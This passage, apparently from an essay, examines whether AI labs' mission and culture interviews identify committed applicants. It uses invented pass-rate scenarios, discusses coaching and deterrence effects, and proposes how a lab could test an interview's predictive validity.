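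| Invented case | Committed who pass | Uncommitted who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coaching | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 86% |
| Uncommitted applicants get coaching | 48 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 71% |
| Same coaching, but half the uncommitted don't apply | 48 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 83% |
| Same coaching, but only 30 of 100 applicants are committed | 24 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 41% |

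Without an interview, 60% of the people hired would be committed. After coaching, the interview raises that share by only about 11 percentage points, and it turns away 12 committed applicants. Even if coaching also helped every committed applicant pass, that share would be only 75%.

The first case probably overstates how well the interview measures commitment. The correlation between being committed and passing is about 0.59, higher than the average of 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues found between structured interviews and job performance. In the second case, with coaching, it drops to about 0.32. These correlations aren't strictly comparable with theirs, but the second case seems more realistic even for an interview that nobody has been coached for.

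The last row may matter most to Anthropic. If Dario Amodei is right that more people are now applying for the money, uncommitted people could make up a much larger share of those who pass, even if the interview is as good as it was in 2021.

### Deterrence and fair warning

The third row is the best argument for mission interviews. If half of the uncommitted applicants stay away because they expect awkward questions about their motives, the lab recovers most of what it lost to coaching. An interview could therefore be worth holding even if it is bad at telling committed applicants from uncommitted ones.

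The US government's personnel office (OPM) takes a similar view of questionnaires about fit. Its *Job-Fit Measures* says employers typically give them before other assessments so that applicants can drop out early, and describes research on using them to reject people as "still in its infancy". By that standard, Anthropic's culture interview comes late, because applicants who reach the final round have already spent many hours on the process and are unlikely to withdraw. The "Why Anthropic?" question on the application form and news coverage of the share-price question are better placed to deter people.

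Values interviews might also discourage good candidates from applying, such as a careful engineer who dislikes talking about her feelings. They might also discourage an economist who thinks no company should be building AGI, though some labs would be glad of that.

A whole interview, like the share-price question, can tell newcomers what the company expects of them. If that makes them more willing to raise moral conflicts later, the interview could improve their behaviour even if its scores don't predict that behaviour at all. A study that only compared scores with later conduct would not detect this benefit.

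### How a lab could test its own interview

A lab would first need to decide what committed employees do differently, and write it down before looking at any results. It could record how often people report safety problems, whether they follow testing rules when a deadline is close, and whether they stay. Hough and Oswald stress in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that an interview and the outcome it is meant to predict should concern the same thing. A culture interview that failed to predict coding speed might still predict who would refuse to sign off on an untested model. But an employee may go years without facing that decision.

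The lab would then have to record a score for every question from at least two interviewers who hadn't compared notes. If they regularly disagreed about the same answer, the score would depend too much on who was scoring. The lab should also record whether candidates had used a coach or practised with AI, although some would lie about it. Managers who later judge the employees' conduct shouldn't know the scores, because a manager who knows that a new employee did badly on ethics may watch her more closely.

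The hardest part of testing whether these interviews predict behavior is that a lab must hire some people who did badly in them, or it can't find out how they would have behaved. It could hold the interviews as usual for a few months but keep the scores sealed and hire on skills alone. If the true correlation between scores and later behavior were 0.15, the lab would need about 350 new employees for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation were 0.38, it would need about 50. At its 2026 rate of growth, Anthropic could hire 350 people in under two months.

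To test whether the interview deters people from applying, a lab could mention it in a random half of its job adverts and compare who applies. Large hiring experiments are possible. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to different types of interview or to a control group.

None of the three labs mentions such a test in its public guidance to applicants, though one may have run a test privately or published it elsewhere. A lab that already scores its mission interviews would mainly have to hire without using the scores for a few months, which may be difficult for a company that believes the wrong employee could be dangerous.
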